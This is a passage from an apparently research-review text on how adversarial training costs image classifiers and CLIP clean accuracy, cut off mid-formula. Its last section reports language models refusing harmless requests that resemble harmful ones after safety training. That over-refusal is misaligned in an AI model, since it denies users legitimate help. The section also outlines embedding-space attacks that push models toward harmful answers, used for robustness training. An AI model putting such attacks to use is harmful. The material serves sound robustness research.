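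The spread of error rates across classes is likely to widen somewhat even if adversarial training affects all classes equally. If training had multiplied the odds of an error by the same factor in every class, and class error rates roughly follow a beta distribution, their standard deviation would have grown by about 28%. The actual increase was half of that, so this result is not evidence that the hardest ImageNet classes lost more than their share of accuracy. With corrected labels that allow several right answers for an image, the standard deviation rose by 19%, still less than an equal rise in odds would produce.

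The standard deviation doesn't show which classes lost accuracy, and Amerehi and Healy did not measure how similar the classes are. A few groups of similar classes could have lost a lot of accuracy without widening the overall spread much. The next section covers datasets made up entirely of similar classes, which are a more direct test.

### Closeness or difficulty?

On CIFAR-10, it's hard to separate the effect of a class's closeness to other classes from the effect of its difficulty. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides the dataset into five hard and five easy classes by how many hard examples each contains. The hard classes are birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs, and the easy ones are horses and the four vehicle classes. Almost any difference between the two groups could be explained by either closeness or difficulty.

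Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *DAFA* by keeping the same cat images and changing the other classes. They trained one TRADES network on cats, dogs, horses, deer and birds, and another on cats, planes, ships, trucks and cars. Under attack, cats were the least accurate class in the first network and the most accurate in the second. The cat images were equally varied in both, so the other classes must have caused the difference.

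This is good evidence that similar classes reduce robustness. It doesn't show that they raise the accuracy cost, because the comparison uses attacked images and includes no normally trained networks. A normally trained network would probably also confuse cats with dogs more often than with ships.

Tian and colleagues instead removed one class and retrained. Of 200 attacked cat images that a network had classified as dogs, 119 became robustly correct after the dog class was removed. The other 81 still failed, so dogs were the main obstacle for many of these images but not all. This result, too, covers only attacked images.

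Lee and colleagues also trained networks to tell birds from one other class. Deer were the closest to birds in a robust network's features, followed by horses and then trucks. Accuracy on birds rose with distance after both normal and adversarial training, and the difference in accuracy between the two classes shrank. But they tested the normally trained networks on clean images and the adversarially trained ones under attack, so the difference between the two kinds of network combines the effects of the training and the attack.

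A third result contradicts the explanation of Xu and colleagues more directly. Lee and colleagues found that, across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy was higher for classes whose average features were farther from those of other classes, and was not correlated with how spread out a class was. However, they measured distance and spread in the features of TRADES networks, the same kind of network whose errors they wanted to explain, so the errors may have affected the distances.

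Lee and colleagues also extend the two-class model by varying the distance between the centers. They prove that the spread-out class has a lower error when the other class is farther away, both for the best ordinary classifier on clean inputs and for the best robust classifier under attack. In the earlier example, with centers at −3 and 3, the robust cut-off raised B's clean error by 1.8 percentage points. With centers at −4 and 4, it raises that error by 0.4 points, from 0.5% to 0.8% (the increase is calculated before rounding). But the odds of an error grow by a factor of 1.6 in the closer pair and 1.7 in the distant one. In this model, closeness makes the loss larger in percentage points but not in odds, much as it did for cats and cars.

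### Adjusting the training of whole classes

If similar classes take accuracy from one another, training can shift some of it back. The method that Lee and colleagues propose, distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), gives each class $i$ a weight $W_i$, which starts at 1. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. Whenever class $i$ is harder than class $j$, meaning that $p_i(i) < p_j(j)$, some weight moves from $j$ to $i$:

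$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \lambda\, p_i(j)\,p_j(j), \qquad W_j \leftarrow W_j - \lambda\, p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

Each class's weight multiplies its classification loss and its perturbation budget. Suppose the network gives attacked cats an average probability of 0.20 for "dog" and attacked dogs 0.45 for "cat". With λ = 1, a weight of 0.09 moves from dogs to cats, which raises the cats' budget from 8 levels to 8.7 and lowers the dogs' to 7.3. If attacked cats instead get 0.02 for "truck" and attacked trucks get 0.70 for "cat", a weight of 0.014 moves from trucks to cats.

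The table gives Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 or its variant PreActResNet-18. FRL, from Xu and colleagues, changes the weight or budget of classes whose error exceeds the average by too much. CFA adjusts the budget and the stability term for each class. BAT balances errors by the image's true class and by the wrong class predicted for it. WAT puts more weight on the worst class.

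| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| FRL | 83.0% | 71.9% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 65.2% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| BAT | 87.2% | 74.0% | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 70.6% | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

DAFA improved the worst class's robust accuracy by nine points, more than any other method, and lowered average robustness by less than one. This supports the idea that similar classes limit each other's robustness. DAFA had only a small effect on clean accuracy. The worst class gained about two points, less than with FRL, BAT or WAT, none of which uses the distance between classes. BAT had the highest clean accuracy but lost about four points of average robustness, so it mostly made the usual trade of robustness for clean accuracy.

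Methods like these can redistribute clean errors between classes without reducing the total. In Xu and colleagues' own experiments with PGD training on CIFAR-10, one version of FRL lowered the worst class's clean error from 33.8% to 22.5%, while the average rose from 15.5% to 16.0%. About a third of the worst class's error therefore depended on how training balanced the classes. On SVHN the same version also lowered the average, from 9.4% to 7.9%. Longer training may explain part of that drop, because FRL starts from a network that has already had adversarial training.

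After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised the loss weight of every class with below-average accuracy. In adversarially trained networks, this reduced the gap between the worst class and the average from about 30 points to about 10. But average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75.0%, and average robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%.

Tian and colleagues lowered β from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone. This raised the robust accuracy of cats from 26.2% to 33.6% and lowered that of dogs from 43.0% to 34.1%. The 7.4-point gain for cats was slightly smaller than the 8.9-point loss for dogs.

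Most work in this area has aimed mainly at robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many training methods designed to narrow robustness differences between classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports that training hard classes toward sharper target probabilities than easy classes improves robust accuracy in the two hardest classes and slightly raises the average.

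Xu and colleagues tried two ways of protecting a single class, deer, and only one raised its clean error. Giving more weight to the stability term for deer left fewer deer close to the decision boundary but raised clean error on deer, as the flattening hypothesis predicts. Giving deer a larger perturbation budget also left fewer deer close to the boundary, but clean error did not rise. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues trained networks to distinguish birds from cats, the class with the larger training budget had higher accuracy both with and without an attack.

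Lee and colleagues attribute the class's gain in clean accuracy under a larger budget to a shift in the boundary. If the larger budget only flattened the scores around the class's images, the class should have lost clean accuracy. Suppose two equally spread classes have centers at −3 and 3 and budgets of 0.5 and 1.5. The attack moves the centers to −2.5 and 1.5, so the best cut-off moves from 0 to −0.5. More clean images from the class with the larger budget then fall on the correct side of the cut-off, and fewer from the other class do. A class's clean accuracy therefore depends on its neighbors' budgets as well as its own, so a fall in clean accuracy doesn't by itself show that the scores became flatter.

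### Pushing classes apart in feature space

Another approach is to separate classes inside the network. Singh looks for the nearest example of another class in each training batch, and aims to remove the part of an image's score vector $z$ that points toward the neighbor's vector $z^*$. Removing that part would mean subtracting a multiple of $z^*$. The published formula subtracts a multiple of $z$:

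$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\,\frac{\langle z, z^*\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\,z$$

The correction multiplies all the scores for an image by the same number, so it can't increase the angle between the image's scores and the neighbor's. With the recommended λ of 0.001 and a neighbor with similar scores, that number is about 0.999. The paper also proves that the correction makes the last layer less steep, but such a uniform reduction wouldn't change the scale-free measure ρ, which divides the logit gap by its rate of change. Unless the code differs from the formula, any gains probably come from other parts of the training.

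Singh adds this step to MART, a method that emphasizes images the network misclassifies. The table compares MART with and without this step to plain PGD training, all on ResNet-18. The figures for PGD training and MART alone come from earlier papers.

| Dataset | Clean: PGD training | Clean: MART | Clean: projection removal | AutoAttack: PGD training | AutoAttack: MART | AutoAttack: projection removal |
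|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 47.6% | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 25.1% | 26.3% |
| SVHN | 89.2% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 48.4% |

Projection removal improved on MART throughout, but its clean accuracy was below that of plain PGD training on both CIFAR datasets, and four points below MART's with a wider network on Tiny-ImageNet. Singh also measured how well the features separated ten CIFAR-100 classes under attack. The ratio of variation between classes to variation within them rose from 0.13 to 0.46. Evidently, separating features better under attack doesn't guarantee a smaller loss of accuracy.

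In the same comparison, the method with the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 penalizes differences between the features of an image and its attacked copy, without pushing classes apart. The penalty changes only the attacked copy's features. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 87.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack. Part of its advantage may come from selecting the version of the network with the best sum of clean and robust accuracy, whereas Singh selected versions by robust accuracy alone.

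### Features that similar classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that the most robust networks rely most on features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. This suggests that robustness does not require classes to share fewer features.

A network's score for class $i$ is a sum of contributions, each of them a feature $g_k(x)$ multiplied by a weight $w_{ik}$. Wei and colleagues list these contributions for each attacked test image of class $i$ and average them into a vector $A_i$. They then compare every pair of classes and add up the positive similarities:

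$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}, \qquad \text{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},\,0)$$

Suppose wheels add 3 to the "car" score on car images and 3 to the "truck" score on truck images, a rounded roof adds 2 for cars only, and a cargo bed adds 2 for trucks only. The similarity between the two classes is then 9/13, or 0.69. With ten classes, the total of these similarities, called class attribution similarity (CAS), can range from 0 to 90.

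Wei and colleagues adversarially trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes with a perturbation budget of 8/255. CAS rose from 16.7 after ten passes to 25.6 after 108, when robust accuracy peaked at 47.8%. By the end of training, CAS had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%, and the network relied more on features that belong to a single class than it had at the peak.

Their explanation is that features shared by similar classes, such as wheels, help the network tell a car from a cat but also raise the score for "truck". Early in training, the benefit outweighs the harm. Once the loss on attacked training images is low, the network can reduce it further by no longer using the shared features, even though they would have helped on new images. Training the network to match another network's output probabilities, instead of a single correct label, largely prevents the late fall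 in CAS. Those probabilities can assign some probability to "truck" on an image of a car.

A small model shows why an attack affects shared features more. Each of three classes has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ in the classes that have it, and is zero otherwise. A car's wheels, shared with trucks, help distinguish it from a cat, and some feature shared with cats helps distinguish it from a truck. An attacker can go after whichever of the two happens to be weaker. For the simple loss that Wei and colleagues use, this means that training keeps a class's own feature up to a budget of μ/2, but keeps the shared ones only up to

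$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are 0.50 and 0.36. For budgets between them, training discards the shared features, although they are still useful. Weighting a shared feature as heavily as the class's own feature would make the evidence against any one rival class about 1.4 times as strong relative to the noise. The budget has a similar effect in real networks. When robust accuracy peaked, CAS was 18.9 with a budget of 12/255 and 17.5 with a budget of 16/255.

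CAS does not determine robustness by itself. The network had a higher CAS after ten passes than at the end (16.7 versus 9.0) but lower robust accuracy (36.9% versus 42.5%). Wei and colleagues also report less sharing in normally trained networks, but they measured those networks on clean images and the robust networks on attacked images.

Their results concern robust accuracy, so the effect of shared features on the accuracy cost is still unknown. A network that relies on wheels could separate cars from cats very reliably but leave only a small logit gap between cars and trucks. Most clean errors would then be between similar classes, as the hypothesis predicts, but the cause would be the features the network uses rather than a flat loss surface. A simple first check would be to count how often the network confuses clean images of cars and trucks at the 108th pass and at the last, when it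 shares features between classes to very different degrees.

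## How do fine-grained classes, more data and larger models change the accuracy cost?

Adversarial fine-tuning of the image-text model CLIP often lowers its accuracy more on car models and flower species than on broad categories. This drop changes a lot when the training data or training text changes and the test classes stay the same, so similarity between the classes is probably not the main reason. More data and larger networks reduce the drop. In theory, more data helps because correct labels on altered inputs can mislead a model that has seen few examples, and larger networks help because closer classes need a more finely shaped boundary.

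### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of features and one that does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them on about 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its own caption get similar features. To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text features $t_k$ point in the direction closest to that of the image features $f(x)$:

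$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \cos\big(f(x),\, t_k\big)$$

This works without any training images of those classes, so researchers can fine-tune CLIP on one dataset, usually ImageNet, and test it on many others.

The standard adversarial method, TeCoA, alters ImageNet images so that CLIP matches them to the wrong class texts, then trains the image network to match them correctly. Xing, Wang and colleagues (*Finetune Like You Pretrain*, 2026) and Dong, Zhang and colleagues (*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, 2026) both applied it to a small version of CLIP with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The first four datasets in the table have fine-grained classes and the last three have broad ones. All figures except those in the last column come from Xing and colleagues.

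| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Fall (points) | Relative fall | Odds of error multiplied by | Fall in Dong and colleagues (points; relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 20.2% | 13.4% | 6.7 | 33% | 1.6 | 8.0; 40% |
| Car models | 52.1% | 34.1% | 18.0 | 35% | 2.1 | 25.5; 49% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 87.3% | 82.0% | 5.3 | 6% | 1.5 | 7.9; 9% |
| Flower species | 65.6% | 51.6% | 14.0 | 21% | 1.8 | 20.5; 31% |
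| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 70.6% | 14.5 | 17% | 2.4 | 12.7; 14% |
| STL-10 | 96.4% | 91.5% | 4.9 | 5% | 2.5 | 5.0; 5% |
| Caltech101 | 86.2% | 81.3% | 4.9 | 6% | 1.4 | 7.9; 9% |

In the results of Xing and colleagues, aircraft, cars and flowers lost the largest share of their original accuracy, but the odds of an error rose by the largest factor on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Results were similar for a larger CLIP model fine-tuned with a budget of 4/255 in *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 38.4% on flowers, from 77.9% to 37.8% on cars and from 95.6% to 78.4% on CIFAR-10. The odds of an error rose about sixfold on all three.

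Cat and dog breeds are the exception among the fine-grained datasets. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes, so fine-tuning on it favors keeping the features that distinguish breeds. Its vehicle classes are broad types, such as "taxi", which don't require the network to distinguish one car model from another. The coverage of the fine-tuning data may therefore matter more than how similar the classes are.

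Similar class names do give CLIP small logit gaps. With all features scaled to length one, the difference between the scores of classes $a$ and $b$ is

$$f(x)\cdot(t_a - t_b) \;\le\; \|t_a - t_b\|$$

Similar class names don't make CLIP's answers fragile by themselves, because they reduce the maximum gap between two classes' scores and the gap's sensitivity to changes in the image features by the same factor. If the text features of two car models are 0.2 apart, the gap between their scores can be at most 0.2, and moving the image features by 0.1 changes it by at most 0.02. For a car and a ship whose text features are 0.8 apart, the limits are 0.8 and 0.08. For the answers to become fragile, the fine-tuning would also have to blur the image features that separate the two cars.

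### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself?

Comparing CLIP before and after adversarial fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks, because fine-tuning on unaltered ImageNet images could also reduce its accuracy on cars. Xing and colleagues provide a partial control, a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on 100 unaltered images from each ImageNet class.

In the control, accuracy on cars fell from 52.1% to 46.6%, nearly a third of the 18-point fall after adversarial fine-tuning. On a dataset of food dishes, it fell from 83.8% to 78.0%, about a fifth of the fall after adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, it rose slightly, from 57.2% to 58.1%. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy by almost the same amount on cars (18.0 points) and CIFAR-100 (17.1 points), but relative to the control, it lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on cars and 18.0 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 also contains groups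 of similar classes, so this isn't a clean comparison of fine and broad classes.

The control probably understates the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, because it used about a twelfth of the images and half the learning rate. Comparing accuracy only with the original CLIP can also hide a loss from adversarial training. A refined version of TeCoA seemed to improve CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet, from 59.8% to 61.7%, but the control reached 67.2%.

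The drop in accuracy on each dataset depends on the training data. Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP adversarially on a million images and captions from the web, training it to match each attacked image with its own caption. The drop on cars shrank from 18.0 points to 7.2, while the drop on cat and dog breeds grew from 5.3 to 7.6. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 32.2% to 34.9%, so the smaller drop on cars did not come from lower overall robustness.

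That experiment changed the images and the text together. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) kept the ImageNet images and changed only the text that guides the attacks and the training. With pixel changes of up to 4/255 allowed, replacing class labels with detailed captions raised clean accuracy on cars from 27.4% to 40.1% and on pet breeds from 71.3% to 80.7%, but lowered it on flowers from 35.9% to 30.6%. The images and the size of the allowed change stayed the same, so distances in pixels cannot explain the 13-point difference on cars.

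Another method, FARE, uses no text in training. It trains the image network to give an attacked image the features that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. For the larger CLIP at 4/255, accuracy on cars fell 14.1 points with FARE and 40.1 with TeCoA. With FARE, accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10 (19.3 points) than on cars, so which of the two datasets has the larger drop depends on the training method.

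Xing and colleagues tested flattening directly in CLIP by measuring the average angle between the features of 256 ImageNet images and those of their attacked copies. The angle was 0.59 radians in the original CLIP and 0.12 after adversarial fine-tuning on web data. Adding two penalties, one on changes in the features and one on changes in the output probabilities, reduced it to 0.10, but average clean accuracy over 14 datasets rose from 54.3% to 55.8%. With only the feature penalty, clean accuracy reached 57.5% and robust accuracy barely changed. Making the features even more stable did not reduce clean accuracy here, possibly because both penalties also keep the network close to the original CLIP.

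Better training targets seem to avoid much of the accuracy loss at the smallest attack budget, but very little of it at a somewhat larger one. Dong and colleagues train CLIP to match attacked images to several levels of category, from "wolf" up to "mammal". At a budget of 1/255, their model's average clean accuracy over 15 datasets was 62.1%, compared with 64.9% for the original CLIP and 52.6% for TeCoA. At 4/255, it was 38.8%, about a point above TeCoA's 37.7%.

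### An earlier comparison with birds and cars

The idea that adversarial training reduces accuracy more on fine-grained classes predates these CLIP experiments. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) adversarially trained a 152-layer network on five datasets. Clean accuracy fell on CUB (200 bird species), Stanford Cars (196 car models) and two other datasets, but not on CIFAR-10.

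Besides having finer-grained classes, CUB had only about 27 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. One of the two other datasets that lost accuracy has only 50 classes, all of them animals. Gulshad and colleagues also chose a separate perturbation size for each dataset, just large enough to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by ten points. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network usually loses nearly all its accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, so the attack in this experiment was probably much weaker than usual. That would explain why CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy, contrary to almost every later result.

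### Adversarial training from the start

Adversarial fine-tuning changes a model that has already learned from far more data. To avoid this, Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the beginning. They used about a billion web images with a mix of original and machine-written captions. Training began with small images and two-step attacks at 4/255 and ended with larger images and four-step attacks at 8/255. The text network had been trained on unaltered data and stayed fixed.

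The table compares ΔCLIP with two ordinary models, OpenAI's CLIP and its public reproduction, OpenCLIP. The last column gives accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255, measured on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 79.4% | 89.6% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Aircraft models | 33.3% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 30.4% |
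| Flower species | 78.2% | 75.6% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 93.6% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 68.0% |
| Caltech101 | 83.4% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 80.4% |
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 61.4% | 62.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP matched or beat at least one of the ordinary models on every dataset in the table except satellite photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool ordinary models, it scored 46.1%, close to OpenCLIP's 46.5% but well below OpenAI's CLIP at 77.5%.

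These results don't show how much accuracy ΔCLIP lost to adversarial training. The comparison has no copy of it trained without attacks, which might have been more accurate still, and ΔCLIP is larger than the other two networks and learned from different data and captions. But the results show that a model can be robust to changes of 4/255 and still tell similar classes apart. An attack lowered ΔCLIP's accuracy by less than four points on cars, compared with 27 points on CIFAR-10, whose classes are much broader. Image quality may explain some of this difference, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, while a sharp photograph of a car shows many parts that help identify the car's model.

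### How correct labels can make a fit worse

More data helps partly because altered examples can mislead a model even when all their labels are correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* by fitting splines, which are smooth curves through a set of points, to a staircase-shaped function.

As a small example, suppose the correct output for any number $t$ is the nearest whole number, and the training inputs are 0 and 1. The smoothest curve through the two training points is the straight line $y = t$. The correct outputs rise in steps, so the line is wrong by up to 0.5 between whole numbers, but it follows the overall rise and predicts exactly 5 at $t = 5$.

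Now we add altered copies 0.2 to either side of each input. The copies at −0.2 and 0.2 have the correct output 0, and those at 0.8 and 1.2 have the correct output 1. The smoothest curve through all six points (a natural cubic spline) is almost level around each original input and climbs steeply between the two. After the last point it continues as a straight line with a slope of only 0.09, so at $t = 5$ it predicts about 1.3 instead of 5.

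The curve can fit the original and altered points perfectly, and no altered copy comes close to a different step. The error arises because two inputs provide very little information about the rest of the staircase, and the fitting method extends the local flatness to places where it has no data. Flattening is therefore harmful in this example, but the large errors occur far from the training inputs, not next to a neighboring step. This differs from the case where a network has too little room between two close examples.

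Unlabeled inputs can reverse the loss of accuracy. In its full form, robust self-training first fits an ordinary model, here the line $y = t$, and uses it to label new inputs. If the new inputs are 2, 3, 4 and 5, their labels are correct. A second curve fitted to all the points, including the altered copies, then has to pass through 5 at $t = 5$. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this procedure does not raise the error on unaltered inputs in linear regression without noise if a perfect predictor exists. On CIFAR-10, adding unlabeled images improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone.

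### When few examples meet close classes

The spline example doesn't depend on how far apart the classes are. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) study a classification problem where both that distance and the number of training examples matter. One feature is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other. The remaining features are random noise, and they outnumber the training examples. The attacker can change only the informative feature, by less than $r/2$, so a classifier that used only that feature would always be right, even under attack.

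With so few examples, some combination of noise features also separates the training data by chance. The classifier with the largest margin uses both kinds of evidence. Adversarial training reduces the useful size of the informative feature from $r/2$ to $r/2-\varepsilon$, so the classifier shifts weight to the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the clean error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2)\,(r/2-\varepsilon)}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma \approx \sqrt{d/n}$$

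where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ is the margin that the noise features provide by chance.

With 1,000 features, 50 examples and classes 12 apart, ordinary training makes almost no errors, while adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 gives a clean error of about 2%. If the classes are 10 apart, ordinary training still makes almost no errors, but the same adversarial training gives an error of about 29%. With the classes 12 apart, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 500 brings the error from adversarial training back to almost zero.

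This is one of the clearest cases of closeness making adversarial training more harmful. The perturbation ranges don't overlap, and the classifier isn't too simple, since the perfect solution is linear. But the attack has to directly target the feature that defines the class, and the theorem requires scarce data. Clarysse and colleagues found a related effect on small subsets of CIFAR-10, using an attack that blacks out a 2×2-pixel square. With few training images, adversarial training led to higher error under that attack than ordinary training, but with many images it helped.

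### Close classes need a more detailed boundary

Even with plenty of data, a network may be too small to represent the boundary it needs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) introduced a simple test problem for such questions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the other lies on a larger sphere with the same center (radius 1.3 in the original experiments). Any boundary between the spheres classifies every input correctly.

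*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* varied the gap between the spheres and found that adversarial training needed a larger network when the gap was smaller. This is because many networks build their boundaries from flat pieces, and a narrower gap requires more of them. In two dimensions, a closed boundary between circles of radius $a$ and $b$ needs at least $\pi/\arccos(a/b)$ straight segments. To withstand an attack with budget $\varepsilon$, the boundary must stay between radii $a+\varepsilon$ and $b-\varepsilon$, which raises this minimum.

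Separating circles of radius 1 and 1.3 takes a boundary of 5 segments without an attack and 6 with an attack budget of 0.04. For circles of radius 1 and 1.1, it takes 8 without an attack and 17 with the same budget. Robustness adds one segment for the first pair and nine for the second. A network limited to ten segments could classify the closer pair accurately but not robustly. The limit here is how detailed the boundary can be, not how steeply the network's scores can change. This fits the rival explanation from the first section better than it fits flattening.

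*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) used the same kind of data to study certified training, which minimizes a guaranteed upper bound on the worst loss instead of searching for an attack. With a small network of 100 hidden units, certified training gave higher clean and robust error than adversarial training, and the difference was large when the spheres were close together. This suggests that close classes increase error more for methods that enforce robustness more strictly, though it doesn't show how adversarial training compares with ordinary training.

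On real images, the effect of model size is clearer than the effect of distance between classes. The 2019 study that varied the spheres also trained networks of three widths on CIFAR-10, both normally and adversarially, using PGD at 8/255. The table gives accuracy on test images unless marked otherwise, and robust accuracy is measured against a ten-step PGD attack.

| Relative width | Clean, normal training | Clean, PGD training | Accuracy cost (points) | Odds of error multiplied by | Clean on training images, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
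|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 27.3 | 4.1 | 56.1% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 78.4% | 14.1 | 3.4 | 81.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 9.6 | 3.2 | 99.7% | 43.2% |

Adversarial training lowered the widest network's accuracy by about a third as many percentage points as the narrowest one's, and the drop was also smaller in odds. The reason for the errors changed with width too. After PGD training, the narrowest network classified only 56% of its training images correctly, compared with 87% after normal training. This could be because a network that narrow can't represent a steep enough function or a boundary of the right shape. The widest network classified almost all its training images correctly, so its remaining drop in accuracy came from a failure to generalize, like the generalization gaps reported by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues.

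Increasing the pixel distance between classes of real images did not reliably reduce the accuracy cost. The same study did this by pushing every pixel value toward black or white. At a moderate setting, the accuracy cost rose from 9.6 to 13.4 points. It almost vanished when every value was fully black or white, but mainly because normal training had become much less accurate (80.3% for normal training and 80.0% for PGD training). If pixel distance between classes determined the accuracy cost, the cost should have fallen steadily as the distance grew.

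### How much data and scale have recovered so far

The networks with the highest robust accuracy are large and trained on extra images, many of them made by generative models. The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues and the most robust one in Bunzel's collection both have clean accuracies of nearly 94%. The Bartoldson network is 73.7% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with about 50% for the PGD-trained networks in the first section.

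These clean accuracies are only two or three points below that of a normally trained WideResNet-28-10. This gap understates the loss from adversarial training, because a normally trained network of the same size with the same extra images would probably exceed 96%. Even so, most of the clean accuracy that standard PGD training loses on CIFAR-10 seems recoverable without giving up robustness, so a loss of eight to ten points is avoidable at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

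Robust accuracy is improving more slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that predict robust accuracy, but not the accuracy cost, from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, the curves predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that getting far beyond 74% through scale alone is impractical. The limit is below 100% partly because people also misread some of the altered images, as the earlier section on changes of class described.

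When Xing and colleagues increased their web data for CLIP from 100,000 to a million images, average clean accuracy rose modestly, from 53.7% to 55.8%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 31.8% to 37.7%. Like the other results on data and scale above, these are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show whether the images a network classifies correctly again were the ones close to another class.

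## Do language models lose accuracy on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones?

Language models usually refuse more harmless requests after adversarial training, and the increase tends to be much larger for requests that resemble harmful ones. One model answered almost all of these requests before the training and refused half of them afterwards, while still answering nearly every ordinary harmless request. But refusal training without an adversary can have the same effect, and no study has tested whether flatter scores cause the refusals. Training on harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones recovers much of the lost accuracy.

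### Refusing or answering as a two-class decision

A model should refuse to explain how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. It should answer someone who asks how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. This pair comes from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. The two requests are close in wording and in topic but belong to different classes. The model's choice can be written as a score:

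$$r(x) = \log P(\text{refuse}\mid x) - \log P(\text{answer}\mid x)$$

The model refuses a request when $r$ is positive. Refusing a harmless request corresponds to an image classifier misclassifying an unaltered image.

The best-known test set for wrongful refusals is XSTest. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes it as having 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as a typical harmless lookalike. People wrote the XSTest requests by hand, while OR-Bench has a larger number of automatically generated lookalikes.

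Refusal rates depend on how researchers identify refusals. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes two methods for XSTest: searching the response for set phrases and asking GPT-4 whether it is a refusal. A phrase search may miss a polite explanation that steers the user elsewhere, which GPT-4 can count as a refusal. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Tests need to include both harmless and harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything makes no mistakes on the harmful ones. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. The models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so this result doesn't show how more safety training would affect a single model.

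### What the training perturbs

A language model turns each piece of text (a token) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Changing the embeddings is much cheaper than searching for new text. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use this in a method called CAT. For each harmful request $x$, ten gradient steps find a change δ to the embeddings that makes a harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely. For their three 7-billion-parameter models, the change to each token is at most 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's length. Training then minimizes

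$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

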